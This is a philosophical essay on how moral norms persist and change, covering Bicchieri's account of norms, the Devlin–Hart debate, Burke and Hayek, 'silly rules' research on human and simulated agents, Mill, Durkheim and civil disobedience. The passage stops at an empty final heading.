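# How Moral Norms Change: Dissenters, Moral Progress and the Difficulty of Predicting New Norms

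## What a moral norm is and what keeps it in force

Moral norms are the shared rules by which members of a society judge conduct right or wrong and treat one another accordingly. They cover matters as different as killing, lying, sexual conduct and what a person owes to strangers. Societies enforce these rules mostly without police or courts, and they also revise them. Many countries have gone from norms against same-sex marriage to norms in favour of it, and slavery, which respectable people once defended in public, now has almost no open defenders. Before the norms changed, some of the people who pressed for such changes were shunned by neighbours, dismissed by employers or jailed. Moral and political philosophers ask how a society ought to treat such people, while sociologists, psychologists and economists study how norms persist and change.

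The word "norm" is confusing because writers use it for what most people do, for what the law demands and for what a person privately believes. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri imagines a country where bribing officials is common and tolerated, even though it is illegal and many people condemn it. To work out whether a man there pays bribes, you would need to know what he expects of other people, because he might pay them even if he condemns bribery.

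### Norms as expectations

Bicchieri uses those expectations to define a social norm. A rule is a social norm in a population, for a certain type of situation, when enough members know that the rule exists and applies to such situations, and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it (empirical expectations) and that enough others think they ought to follow it (normative expectations). Some people must also believe that others may reward or punish them, but the normative expectation is enough for those who find it reasonable.

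People differ in how many others they need to see conforming before they conform themselves, so "enough" has no fixed value. A norm can also exist when nobody follows it, if people are willing to comply but doubt that others will. Most compliance is automatic, and Bicchieri does not suppose that people reason through these conditions each time. The beliefs behind their compliance become apparent only when something contradicts them.

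Indoor smoking is a good example. In the 1960s, a smoker lit up at her office desk without a thought. She saw colleagues do the same and had no reason to think they disapproved. If any norm applied, it protected her, since a colleague who coughed and asked her to stop risked looking fussy. At a friend's dinner today, in a private flat where no smoking ban applies, the same woman takes her cigarette out to the balcony in the rain. She has watched other guests do this for years, and she is sure the others would think badly of her if she smoked at the table.

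We can test whether a guest smokes on the balcony because of a norm by changing her expectations. For example, the host might light a cigarette and pass round an ashtray, and three guests might join in. If she then smokes at the table too, her preference for going outside was conditional, and she had been following a norm. If she stays on the balcony because a child is asleep in the next room, and would do so whatever the others did, she is acting on her own moral conviction.

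The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) lists the turn against smoking in public without asking permission among the sudden changes in settled behaviour that researchers understand poorly. Legal bans arrived in the same decades, so it is hard to say how much of the change the norm produced by itself. Laws that trigger a change of norm also often result from shifting attitudes and growing social pressure, according to Andrighetto and Vriens's *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* (2022).

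Game theory shows why expectations matter so much to norms. Suppose two smokers share a small office. Each one's first choice is to smoke while the other refrains. The second is that neither smokes, the third is that both do, and the last is to refrain while breathing the other's smoke. Each is better off smoking whatever the other does, so both smoke, although both would prefer that neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that both accept a norm against smoking and expect each other to keep it. On Bicchieri's account, their rankings change so that each wants to do what the other does. Each now likes best that neither smokes, then that both do, then smoking alone, and last refraining alone.

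The new game has two stable outcomes, the clear room and the smoky one, and which one the pair reaches depends on what each expects the other to do. So a norm can seem secure for years and still collapse quickly once people stop expecting each other to keep it.

### Norms as patterns of sanctioning

Other theorists start from how people treat rule-breakers. The political scientist Robert Axelrod held that a norm exists where people regularly act in a certain way and others punish them when they do not. The sociologist James Coleman identified a norm with the set of sanctions that steer the behaviour. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) offers a recent version, in which a behaviour is normative when a widely shared, conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its opposite. A sanction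 is any utterance or act that conveys approval or disapproval, even a raised eyebrow. A pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because of precedent, as when they frown at what they have seen others frown at.

Both definitions count the present rule against smoking at a dinner table as a norm, but they differ on other cases. Many bathers keep their swimsuits on at a public beach only because they would otherwise face a penalty, and would do so even if half the beach were naked. Theorists who define norms by sanctions would call this a norm, but Bicchieri would not, because the bathers' choice does not depend on what others do. In the reverse case, people keep a rule because each believes the others would mind if it were broken, though nobody in the group minds or ever comments. Bicchieri would call that a norm, and Leibo and colleagues would not.

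The two accounts also differ on scale. Bicchieri's conditions can hold in a group of a few people, so by her account a family that makes everyone wash their hands on coming home has a norm. Leibo and colleagues use the word only for rules that bind strangers across a society.

The anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, a starving people in Uganda, is the hardest case for any definition of a norm that relies on observed behaviour. As Bicchieri retells it, the Ik repaired leaking roofs at night, so that no neighbour could offer help and earn a favour in return, and hunted alone to avoid having to share. An observer would see almost no reciprocity, but only a norm of reciprocity explains their secrecy. Later anthropologists have disputed Turnbull's portrait, but the case is coherent even as a hypothetical.

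Bicchieri's definition has an advantage for studying change, because expectations can shift before behaviour does. Someone who counts only sanctions, such as frowns and fines, may miss that a norm has already lost its support. But sanctions are visible, and they provide much of the evidence from which people form their expectations.

### Moral norms, conventions and laws

Driving on the right is a convention, and so is answering the telephone with "hello" in English. Any other word would do as well, and each person says "hello" because others do. Nobody has an interest in breaking a convention, so people keep it as long as they expect others to. Following norms of fairness or honesty often means giving something up, so these norms also depend partly on people expecting approval for following them and disapproval for breaking them.

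Moral norms, as Bicchieri uses the term, differ from both because they call for unconditional commitment. That everyone else refrains from murder is not a good reason to refrain from murder. She qualifies this herself: the testimony of concentration-camp survivors and the recollections of SS officers show how far such commitments can give way when everyone nearby has abandoned them. And she places the boundary in people's attitudes, so that one and the same rule can be an unconditional conviction for one person and a social norm for her neighbour. Most of what goes by the name of public morality seems to be mixed in this way. Some people would keep the rule against lying in a society of liars. Many more keep it while they can count on others to do the same. A moral norm in the everyday sense is therefore a norm of the conditional kind that many of its followers also believe to be right. (Whether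 people reliably tell moral rules from conventions is a matter psychologists dispute.)

Laws differ from both moral norms and conventions in being written down and backed by formal penalties, but the more important difference for how they change is that legal systems include rules for changing them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), distinguished primary rules, which tell people what they must or must not do, from secondary rules, which are about the primary ones. A statute that forbids smoking in restaurants is a primary rule. Secondary rules settle how a legislature may pass or repeal the statute, how a judge can recognise it as valid law, and who decides whether a covered terrace counts as indoors. Hart thought that a community with only primary rules would suffer because its rules could grow and decay slowly, but nobody could change them on purpose.

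Informal morality has almost no procedure for changing its norms. No assembly can vote to make breaking promises morally acceptable, and no court can rule that a taboo has lapsed. Some churches and professions amend their codes by a set procedure, but those codes bind only their members, and a vote does not by itself change what the members think of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing the philosopher Ryan Muldoon, says there is no simple way to change a social norm deliberately, as there is with a law.

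Someone who opposes a law can obey it while campaigning for repeal, and everyone will know the day the campaign succeeds. Changing a moral norm requires changing what people expect of each other. An opponent can argue against the norm, but others may keep complying as long as they see everyone else comply. If she breaks it publicly, she directly affects those expectations but also exposes herself to sanctions.

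### How people learn and enforce norms

Children learn norms early and begin enforcing them almost immediately. *Norm Dynamics* (Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn, 2023), a review of research across the social sciences, describes experiments in which adults taught three-year-olds an arbitrary way of doing something. When a puppet then did it wrongly, the children protested vigorously. By six, children will give up something of their own to punish unfair behaviour. Much of the learning is by imitation, and children copy even steps that they know to be irrelevant to the goal. Adults also imitate, especially the majority and people of high standing, and they will adopt rules that do not reflect their own preferences if they think the rules are typical of their group. Parents and elders also teach norms deliberately.

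The most common sanctions among adults are informal. Gelfand and colleagues report a study of daily life in which people confronted a norm violator directly when they had more power or had suffered the offence themselves, and gossiped when they had less power and stood to lose more from retaliation. Gossip can be effective too because, as Leibo and colleagues point out, a sanction doesn't have to reach its target to have an effect. Everyone who hears of it learns what the group disapproves of. When friends talk disapprovingly about the guest who smoked during dessert, they all learn not to do the same, even if the guest never hears about it.

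Much of the reach of moral norms comes from third-party punishment, in which someone the offence did not harm accepts a loss to punish the offender. In laboratory experiments, one player watches a second divide money unfairly with a third, and can give up some of his own payment to reduce the second player's. Some people do this, and more readily the worse the violation. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) note in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that both laboratory and field data show people punishing non-cooperators even in one-off encounters. The size of the effect is less certain. Gelfand and colleagues cite evidence that third-party punishment is far rarer among strangers in the laboratory than punishment by the victim, and that bystanders punish more when they care about the person harmed.

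### Why punishment can stabilise almost any rule

Punishing people who break a rule takes time and can start a quarrel, while everyone benefits when the rule is kept. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that this creates a puzzle, because people can cooperate but leave the punishing to others. These free riders do better than the punishers, so punishment should die out.

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, solved the problem of who punishes people who fail to punish by adding a strategy they called moralist. Moralists cooperate, punish those who do not, and also punish those who fail to punish. If failure to punish counts as an offence at every level, the same rule covers people who fail to punish non-punishers, and no further rule is needed.

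In a hypothetical group of twenty moralists, for example, each member gives up 5 units to observe a custom, and each of the other nineteen will take 1 unit from anyone who breaks it. A member who breaks the custom saves 5 units but loses 19. A member who observes it but lets an offender off saves the units he would have used to punish, say 2, but then loses 19 because the others punish him too. So everyone complies and is ready to punish, and since everyone complies, they lose almost nothing by being ready.

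The calculation did not depend on whether the custom does any good. The custom might be sharing meat with the hungry, avenging every insult or refusing to eat with a despised caste. If it harms the group, a member who drops it spares himself a small part of the harm, but that saving is small compared with a loss of 19. This is what "or anything else" in the title means.

The result shows that a harmful norm can persist once it is common, but not how often harmful norms become common. Competition may eliminate some of them, because in the evolutionary framework that Gelfand and colleagues adopt, norms that do better than their rivals tend to spread, though usually by small steps. The model also depends on people punishing those who fail to punish, and there is some evidence that people do this. The Turkana of Kenya rely on informal sanctions to keep men taking part in dangerous raids. When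 Turkana people heard invented stories, they wanted to punish those who shirked their duty to punish. They were also hostile to anyone who punished alone without consulting others, a restraint that the simple model doesn't include.

Even with those limits, the result suggests that a norm can last without serving its society. Corruption, for example, can persist even when it brings a society to the brink of collapse. But the mechanism that keeps a cruel custom in place also protects honesty and the sharing of food, and open disobedience weakens the expectations that support good and bad norms alike.

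### Three views of the dissenter

A dissenter is a person who openly breaks a prevailing norm, rightly or wrongly. The enforcement view is that a society may and should uphold its shared morality against her, because its stability depends on that morality. The dissent view is that a society should protect her, because it finds its moral errors through people like her. The sorting view is that a society should enforce some kinds of norms and leave others open to revision.

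The disagreement is partly about values and partly about facts. Does a society disintegrate when its members stop sharing a morality, or does it only change? If some norms should be open to revision and others not, which ones are open, and who may decide? What standard could anyone use to call a new norm an improvement, when the people judging it have usually grown up under it? How do a few dissenters change a majority whose members are all watching each other? Can anyone predict which of today's offences the next generation will accept?

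## The case for enforcing shared norms

The best-known claim that a society falls apart when its members stop sharing a morality came from Patrick Devlin, an English judge. He was replying to a 1957 report by a British government committee under Sir John Wolfenden, which recommended that homosexual acts between consenting adults in private should no longer be a crime. At the end of 1954, the prisons of England and Wales had held 1,069 men for homosexual acts. The committee thought the criminal law should keep public order and decency and protect people from offence, injury and exploitation. It considered private morality beyond that "not the law's business", but added that saying so did not condone private immorality. John Stuart Mill had reached much the same position a century earlier, arguing that only harm to others justifies coercion.

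### Devlin's argument

In *The Enforcement of Morals*, a lecture to the British Academy, Devlin (1959) began with the rule that a victim's consent is no defence to murder. He argued that if the law existed only to protect individuals, they could waive its protection, and that a man who kills only on request is no danger to anyone else. Devlin concluded that the law must be upholding a moral principle, the sanctity of life, on which the whole society relies. He thought the laws against duelling, suicide pacts and incest between brother and sister also upheld moral principles, since people can do all these things in private without disturbing anybody.

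His general argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A society consists partly of shared ideas about how its members should live. Without them it could not exist.
2. A society may use the law to protect whatever its existence depends on, as it does when it punishes treason.
3. Immoral acts can weaken the shared morality, even if they take place in private and injure nobody.
4. A society may therefore use the law against immorality, and nobody can mark out in advance an area of morals that the law may never enter.

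Devlin's main example was marriage. England adopted monogamy because it was Christian, but family life has since developed around it, so Devlin held that even a resident who can prove polygamy is better must follow the rule. He also argued that a man who gets drunk at home every night may harm only himself, but that society would suffer if half the population did the same, and that no theory can set the number at which society may intervene.

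Devlin was more cautious about what a society should do than about what it may do. He thought the law should punish only what lies beyond the limits of tolerance, and that a majority's dislike of a practice is not nearly enough. His standard was the reasonable man, or the man in the jury box: a practice is immoral for the law's purposes if twelve people drawn at random could be expected to agree, after discussion, that it is. They must feel real reprobation and have considered the matter calmly. Devlin accepted disgust as a sign that a practice had reached the limit, provided it was deeply felt and not manufactured. He also wanted the law to respect privacy where possible and to be slow to act on any new question, because tolerance shifts from one generation to the next.

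Real juries, as well as the imaginary one, matter to Devlin's scheme. He observed that jurors who find a law too harsh sometimes take a very merciful view of the facts, so a moral rule becomes hard to enforce once ordinary people stop believing in it. His own views on homosexual offences were milder than his theory. According to The New York Review of Books, he told the Wolfenden Committee that he could not recall ever sending a man to prison for a homosexual offence, and proposed a compromise that kept the most serious offence and relaxed the law on the others.

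Devlin conceded that a dissenter may be right. He said that historians may one day side with the rebels, and a perceptive subject may do so at the time, but no government can leave rebellion to individual judgement. People who hold the enforcement view therefore do not have to believe that the prevailing morality is true, which makes their view harder to dismiss. They can admire a dissenter afterwards and still think that her neighbours were entitled to stop her.

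### Hart's replies

H. L. A. Hart answered Devlin in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963). He agreed that no society could exist without some shared morality, in particular rules against killing, stealing and dishonesty. But he found no evidence that private departures from accepted sexual morality endanger a society. Devlin had offered only a remark that history shows the loosening of moral bonds to be an early stage of disintegration, which Hart thought deserved no more credit than the emperor Justinian's statement that homosexuality caused earthquakes. Hart also thought there was much evidence against Devlin's apparent assumption that morality is a single web, so that anyone who breaks its sexual rules will probably break the others too.

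Hart also suspected that Devlin had slid from the plausible claim that every society needs some shared morality to the absurd claim that a society is identical with the morality it has at a given moment. If the second claim were true, no society could ever change its morality, because one society would vanish and another would take its place. Every moral change would then destroy a society, but only by definition, and we can't learn from a definition what would actually happen. Hart compared a change in sexual morality to a peaceful amendment of the constitution, which a country can survive and even profit from.

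Paternalism is another solution to the consent puzzle. Laws against selling narcotics protect buyers from themselves, and the rule that nobody can consent to being killed may do the same. Devlin said only one explanation was possible, so a second plausible one refutes that part of his case.

Hart's remaining objection seems to me the most damaging. He distinguished positive morality, which a group actually accepts, from critical morality, the general principles that people use to judge it. Twelve jurors can establish what the positive morality is, but not that anyone ought to enforce it. Hart pointed to societies that condemned and punished association between white and black people, where a jury might well have been calm, unanimous and sincerely disgusted. It might be better for a society to disintegrate if it exists mainly to persecute a minority.

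Parliament legalised private homosexual acts between men in England and Wales in 1967, subject to conditions. Sexual morality there has changed a great deal since, and the society has not dissolved. This is only one example, but it is the one Devlin and Hart were arguing about.

### What a defender can still say

A defender can reply that Devlin never needed to predict collapse. As *Legislating Morality* (2012) reconstructs the argument, many acts of treason do no damage either, and the state may punish them because they belong to a type of act that is capable of destroying it. On this reading, England's survival after 1967 does not refute Devlin. But almost any conduct, including public argument for reform, could weaken a shared morality if enough people took it up, so that test is too broad to help a legislator decide what to punish. He needs evidence about the particular norm, which is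 what Hart asked for.

Some writers have tried to make the disintegration thesis empirical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Limits of Law* cite a 2012 article by Steven Lukes and Devyani Prabhat, who hold that a related argument by the sociologist Emile Durkheim can be defended at least partly as an empirical claim. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has revived Durkheim's concern with what binds groups together. *A Durkheimian Interpretation of Legal Moralism According to Jonathan Haidt* concludes that Haidt's position amounts to the disintegration thesis, still without adequate evidence.

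Even so, expert opinion has moved towards Devlin. Lacey (2022) recalls in *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited* that criminal law theorists of the mid-1960s generally thought Hart had won outright. In a 2013 journal issue marking the fiftieth anniversary of Hart's book, well over half the contributors thought Devlin had the stronger case.

I think the best argument for enforcing shared norms starts from Hart's concession that some of them hold a society together. If so, somebody has to work out which ones, and neither Hart nor Devlin had a method for doing so. Breaking a norm could also plausibly undermine it, since open disobedience weakens the expectations behind it. But that hardly applies to the private conduct Devlin was discussing, because a breach that nobody hears about doesn't change anyone's expectations.

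### Knowledge that nobody can state

Another argument for enforcement, which does not depend on predicting social collapse, is that customs may hold knowledge that individuals lack. Edmund Burke, in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), wrote that each person's private stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on what nations have accumulated over the ages. On this view, a reformer who abolishes a custom because he sees no point in it mistakes his own ignorance for evidence that it has none. The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), offered an account of how customs come to hold this knowledge. People follow many rules that they could not justify or even put into words. In Hayek's account, groups that happened upon useful rules did well and others copied them, so a rule may reflect the results of trials that nobody remembers.

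The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the best example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016). Bitter manioc, a root that feeds many people in the Amazon, contains compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in Colombia scrape and grate the roots, wash the pulp, and separate it into fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink but leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. The work takes a large part of the day.

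A cook who wants to find out which steps matter might try boiling the roots and skipping the rest. The bitter taste goes, nobody is sick after dinner, and she saves hours. No test she could carry out in her own kitchen would show her that the other steps mattered. But boiling leaves some of the poison behind, and over years that poison can cause swelling of the thyroid, nerve damage and paralysis of the legs. By then, nobody would think of blaming the recipe. Her neighbours know no more chemistry than she does, but they stay well because they cook as their mothers did.

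People do not always reinvent a good method when they need it. The Portuguese took manioc to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the Amazonian way of preparing it, and Henrich reports that chronic cyanide poisoning was still a health problem in parts of Africa hundreds of years later.

This example supports caution about quick reform, especially where the harm from dropping a norm would be slow, hard to trace and hard to reverse. A reformer who cannot say why a norm exists has a reason to try the change on a small scale and to wait longer than seems necessary before judging it. The example is weaker evidence about morality than about cooking, since nobody has shown that moral norms contain this sort of hidden knowledge as often as recipes do.

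The age of a norm does not show that it is good. Boyd and Richerson's model implies that a norm may last only because people punish those who drop it. Competition between groups selects norms that help a group survive and spread, even if they make many of its members miserable. Everyone who eats manioc wants the poison removed, but a norm that keeps a caste in servitude may enrich the group that enforces it. The servants would have no reason to accept that norm, even if it benefited the group in ways nobody understood. There is also less reason to defer to old norms as knowledge improves. For example, a chemist can now measure the cyanide left after each step of preparing manioc and say which steps the cook could safely skip.

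Hayek, unlike Devlin, preferred that social pressure rather than law uphold moral rules, because a person with strong enough reasons can then break a rule and put up with the disapproval. He thought moral rules could improve gradually only if some people were able to do this. So the argument from inherited knowledge is a better defence of social disapproval than of legal punishment, and it depends on there being some dissenters.

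### A use for pointless rules

Some norms seem to have no hidden benefit, yet people enforce them keenly. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) describes how the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, make arrows. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and mending them. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips the men carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes his arrows much too long and trims them with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the village.

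Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule silly if obeying it brings no direct material benefit to anybody else, and important if it does. They stress that silly rules are not silly to the people who keep them, and argue that these rules let people see whether enforcement is working. A member of a group needs to know whether bystanders will support her if someone cheats her, but serious cheating is rare, and being cheated is a bad way to find out. When someone breaks the dress code, she can watch how bystanders respond without being harmed herself.

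In their model, members of a group meet in pairs, one as the possible victim of an offence and the other as a bystander. Some members always punish offences and others never do. When an important rule applies, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher, because the offender then complies, and loses 1 otherwise. If a share *p* of the members are punishers, the victim's average gain is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, so belonging to the group is worthwhile only when more than half are punishers. (This leaves out a small loss that punishers take to signal that they will punish.) When a silly rule applies, the victim neither gains nor loses, but still learns whether the bystander is a punisher. These encounters are in addition to those involving important rules. Anyone may leave the group, but those who leave do not return.

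Members do not know *p*. Each starts with an estimate expressed as two counts, punishers and non-punishers, and adds to them with each encounter. In a settled group the counts are 30 to 20, an estimate of 60 per cent, and one bystander who fails to punish lowers it only to 30 out of 51, or 59 per cent. After a crisis of confidence the counts are 1.2 to 0.8. The estimate is still 60 per cent, but a single failure now lowers it to 1.2 out of 3, or 40 per cent, and leaving starts to look sensible. If silly rules govern nine encounters in ten, however, the member will on average watch nine more bystanders before her next important encounter, and lose almost nothing by doing so. If six of them are punishers, her estimate returns to 7.2 out of 12, or 60 per cent.

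The simulations, with 100 members in each group, supported this. When the true share of punishers was 60 per cent and only confidence had fallen, about three-quarters of the groups in which nine in ten encounters involved silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Among groups with few silly rules, those that survived lost most of their members first. When members were already confident, silly rules were only a burden, and if showing readiness to punish was very burdensome, they made groups shrink and collapse.

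The same rules also sped up the collapse of groups whose enforcement had really failed. With the true share at 40 per cent, most groups with many silly rules collapsed within a few time steps, while the others lasted longer. In the model this is a good result because the members are better off outside the group, though someone who wants to preserve a society above all else may not welcome it.

The model does not account for how rules affect the people who have to obey them. Offenders are outsiders with no interests of their own, so a dress code that made a tenth of the population miserable would still count as a small burden if it took little effort to enforce. No one in the model can change a rule, or object to one while still following the others.

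A second explanation is that silly rules give people practice at following and enforcing rules. Raphael Köster and colleagues tested this with simulated agents that learn by trial and error, first in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) and then in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). The agents foraged for berries, one kind of which was poisonous. As with manioc, the harm came late, so an agent had trouble connecting it with the berry. In some groups the poisonous berry was taboo, and agents earned a reward for punishing any agent that had eaten it. These groups learned to avoid the poison better than groups without a taboo, because the punishment came soon after the berry was eaten. In other groups a harmless berry was taboo as well. Although this extra rule penalized agents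 for eating harmless food, it produced more offences and so more practice. Agents learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and their overall returns rose.

The researchers chose the taboos and built in the reward for punishing, so the simulations do not show that groups would enforce useful rules by themselves. In the 2020 version, the advantage of the silly rule appeared in the middle stages of learning, which suggests that the rule helps beginners more than it helps a group that already enforces its rules well.

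Both sets of results are early, and later work has mostly tested related questions rather than the central one. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), simulated agents learned norms by watching experienced agents and sustained them as the population changed, without any punishment. So agents can learn the rules without practice in punishing. But these agents were already disposed to follow whatever norms they inferred, so the simulation did not test why anyone would comply, which is the problem enforcement is supposed to solve. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 silly norms to test whether language models can learn a community's rules from its interactions, but not whether such rules help a community last.

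The closest evidence from human groups is an older study by the anthropologist Richard Sosis and the psychologist Eric Bressler (2003). They compared 83 communes in nineteenth-century America, many of which restricted members' food, dress or contact with outsiders. More restrictions went with longer survival in religious communes but not in secular ones. Sosis and Bressler were testing a different idea, that demanding rules keep out uncommitted people, and their data cannot easily separate this effect from the benefits of watching or practising enforcement. The secular communes are a problem for all of these explanations, since their rules should have helped them too.

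## The case for protecting people who break norms

A group that is good at enforcing its rules will enforce harmful ones as reliably as useful ones. Its members may not notice that some rules are harmful, because they learned what counts as harmful from the same people who taught them the rules. According to the dissent view, they need people who break norms to find out which rules are harmful. Mill gave the best-known argument for this view in *On Liberty* (1859). The French sociologist Emile Durkheim gave another, although he thought that a society should abhor crime.

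### Mill on error

In the second chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that a society loses something when it silences an unpopular opinion, whether the opinion is right or wrong.

If a silenced opinion is true, people lose the chance to correct an error. Those who silence it are sure it is false, but Mill argues that they assume their own infallibility when they decide the question for everyone else. If the opinion is false, silencing it still does harm, because people who never hear the accepted view challenged forget the reasons for it and eventually what it means. Mill thought that most often each side has part of the truth, and the unpopular opinion supplies what the accepted one leaves out.

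An obvious objection is that governments already levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgement, so they should be able to suppress dangerous opinions on the same basis. Mill answers that people are entitled to act on a belief because it has survived open attempts to refute it. An engineer who has tested a bridge can open it to traffic without being certain that it will hold, but she couldn't be as confident if she had banned the tests.

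Someone who favours enforcing norms might defend them as useful rather than true, as Devlin did when he argued that a society needs a shared morality whether or not it is correct. Mill had replied a century earlier that the usefulness of a belief is also a matter of opinion, which people need free discussion to settle. His example was the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered the most enlightened man of his age. Marcus persecuted the Christians because he believed that reverence for the old gods held society together. If a ruler that wise could misjudge what his society needed, ordinary officials and jurors should be slow to trust their own judgment about it.

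Mill believed that persecution could defeat the truth. He noted that the Reformation had broken out at least twenty times before Luther, and that the authorities had put it down each time. So a society that leaves dissenters unprotected can't assume that their good ideas will survive. In the England of his day, Mill thought social stigma was a greater danger than the law because it led people to hide their opinions. He thought an employer who could take away a man's living had almost as much power over him as a jailer.

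### Experiments in living and the harm principle

In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, *Of Individuality, as One of the Elements of Well-Being*, Mill extends his argument for freedom of opinion to conduct. Because people can be wrong about how to live, he wants "different experiments of living", so that anyone who wishes can try out a way of life and others can see how it turns out. People can learn only so much about a way of life by arguing about it.

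Mill agreed with Burke that people should learn from accumulated experience. But he thought the experience behind a custom may have been narrow or misread, and that a custom that suits ordinary people may not suit someone with an unusual character. And if customs preserve the results of past trials, somebody had to carry out those trials. A society that lets nobody depart from its customs can keep what it has learned, but it can't add to it or discover that circumstances have changed.

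Conduct cannot be as free as opinion, however. Mill would let a newspaper print the claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but would let the law punish a man for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Under his harm principle, a society may coerce a competent adult, by law or by the pressure of public opinion, only to prevent harm to others. Neither the adult's own good nor others' belief that the conduct is wrong is a sufficient reason. Other people may argue with him, avoid him and warn their friends about him, but they may not set out to punish him.

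Drunkenness shows how the principle works. Mill would not punish a man merely for being drunk. He would punish a policeman who was drunk on duty, and he thought a man who drank away his family's support might deserve punishment for failing his family. Devlin asked what would happen if half the population got drunk every night. Mill's answer would depend on how many of them then neglected their duties to others.

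In his introductory chapter, reprinted as *Individual Freedom*, Mill excluded children from his defense of liberty. Mill, who worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years, also excluded what he called backward societies, for which he considered despotism legitimate if it aimed at improvement and achieved it. This second exception is hard to reconcile with the rest of the book, because it allows a ruler to suppress the customs of a whole people when he is certain what improvement would be, and Mill had objected to that kind of certainty.

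### Durkheim on crime and Socrates

In *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895), Durkheim described crime as an act that offends certain very strong sentiments shared by the members of a society. On this view, an act is a crime because it offends those sentiments, not because of anything in the act itself. His argument does not appeal to individual liberty.

Suppose a society tried to abolish theft by strengthening those sentiments. To prevent the last few thefts, it would have to make everyone feel far more strongly about property. But people who felt that strongly would also be outraged by lapses they used to overlook, such as failing to return a borrowed book, and would begin to treat those as crimes. Durkheim imagined a society of saints with no ordinary crimes, where faults that seem trivial to us would cause a scandal and be punished as crimes. He thought attitudes to violence had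 already changed in this way. As respect for individual dignity grew, attacks on people became rarer, and the law began to punish insults and slander.

A society could eliminate crime only if its shared conscience were strong enough to suppress every difference between its members. Durkheim thought this was impossible, since people differ in heredity and surroundings, and also undesirable. In a passage reprinted in *Normal and the Pathological* (1996), he argued that if moral authority is excessive, nobody dares to criticise it and it can no longer change. He believed that a society could not leave room for idealists ahead of their time without also leaving some for criminals.

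Durkheim's example was Socrates, whom an Athenian jury condemned to death in 399 BC. He identified Socrates' crime as independence of thought and held that it helped prepare a new morality, which the Athenians needed because their traditions no longer suited the conditions they lived in. Medieval heretics were forerunners of liberal philosophy in the same way, since nobody could have established freedom of thought without first violating the rules against it.

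Yet Durkheim also wrote that the verdict on Socrates was just by Athenian law, and that the authorities had punished the heretics justly. This is consistent with calling their offences useful, because the justice of a verdict, in his sense, depends on the community's rules and sentiments at the time, while the usefulness of an offence depends on its later effects, which the jurors could not know. Similarly, a referee can be right to penalise a move that the sport later makes legal. Durkheim also compared crime to pain, which is useful to the body although nobody should like it.

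Durkheim's argument therefore only partly supports the dissent view. It gives a society a reason not to enforce its norms perfectly, but not a reason to protect the people who break them. On his account, Socrates served Athens even though the city executed him.

Many societies now punish robbery severely and heresy not at all, which weakens Durkheim's assumption that a society with room for the idealist must also have room for the criminal. Hart's complaint that Devlin treated morality as a single web applies to Durkheim too, since he wrote as though a society had one level of strictness for everything. Durkheim's point about authority does not depend on that assumption, though. If nobody dares to criticise a norm, people are unlikely to find out that it has stopped serving them.

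### Breaking a norm in order to change it

A critic could accept all this and still ask why dissenters must break a norm when they could argue against it. Dissenters can petition a legislature instead of breaking a law, because secondary rules allow the legislature to repeal it, but no equivalent body exists for informal norms.

In nineteenth-century America, wives took their husbands' surnames by custom. When the abolitionist and suffragist Lucy Stone married in 1855, she kept her own. Her example showed people a respectable married woman living without the custom, which even a persuasive pamphlet against it could not have done. Everyone who wrote to Stone had to decide how to address her. Other women learned that they could keep their names too, but also that they might be penalized for it. In 1879, Massachusetts officials refused to let her vote in a school election under the name Stone.

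Openly breaking a moral norm is one of the few ways to propose changing it. The act is only a proposal, since other people can decline to follow. Dissenters can also argue, tell stories, or found a community with different rules, but eventually someone has to be seen doing the forbidden thing without causing the disaster people expected.

Theories of civil disobedience help show which breaches of a norm are proposals to change it. Martin Luther King wrote in "Letter from Birmingham Jail" (1963) that a person who breaks an unjust law must do so openly, lovingly and with a willingness to accept the penalty. The philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as a public, nonviolent and conscientious political act against the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. The dissenter appeals to the majority's sense of justice, and accepting the penalty helps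 convince them that she is sincere.

In February 1960, four black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and stayed when the staff refused to serve them. Anyone watching could tell which rule they rejected and which they wanted in its place. A light-skinned black customer who let the staff take her for white would have broken the same rule without changing anyone's expectations. A customer who slipped out without paying would have broken a different rule, but he would not have been proposing to change it. He would have wanted everyone else to keep paying so that the lunch counter could stay open.

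So publicity affects whether a breach can change a norm, but it is a poor test of who deserves protection. The men in English prisons in 1954 had good reason to hide what they did, and their secrecy does not make them like the customer who left without paying. Accepting the penalty is also harder when it is informal. A judge hears the case and passes a sentence with an end date, but nobody sets a limit on gossip, shunning or dismissal, so a dissenter who accepts them can't know how much she is agreeing to.

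### Too much deviance

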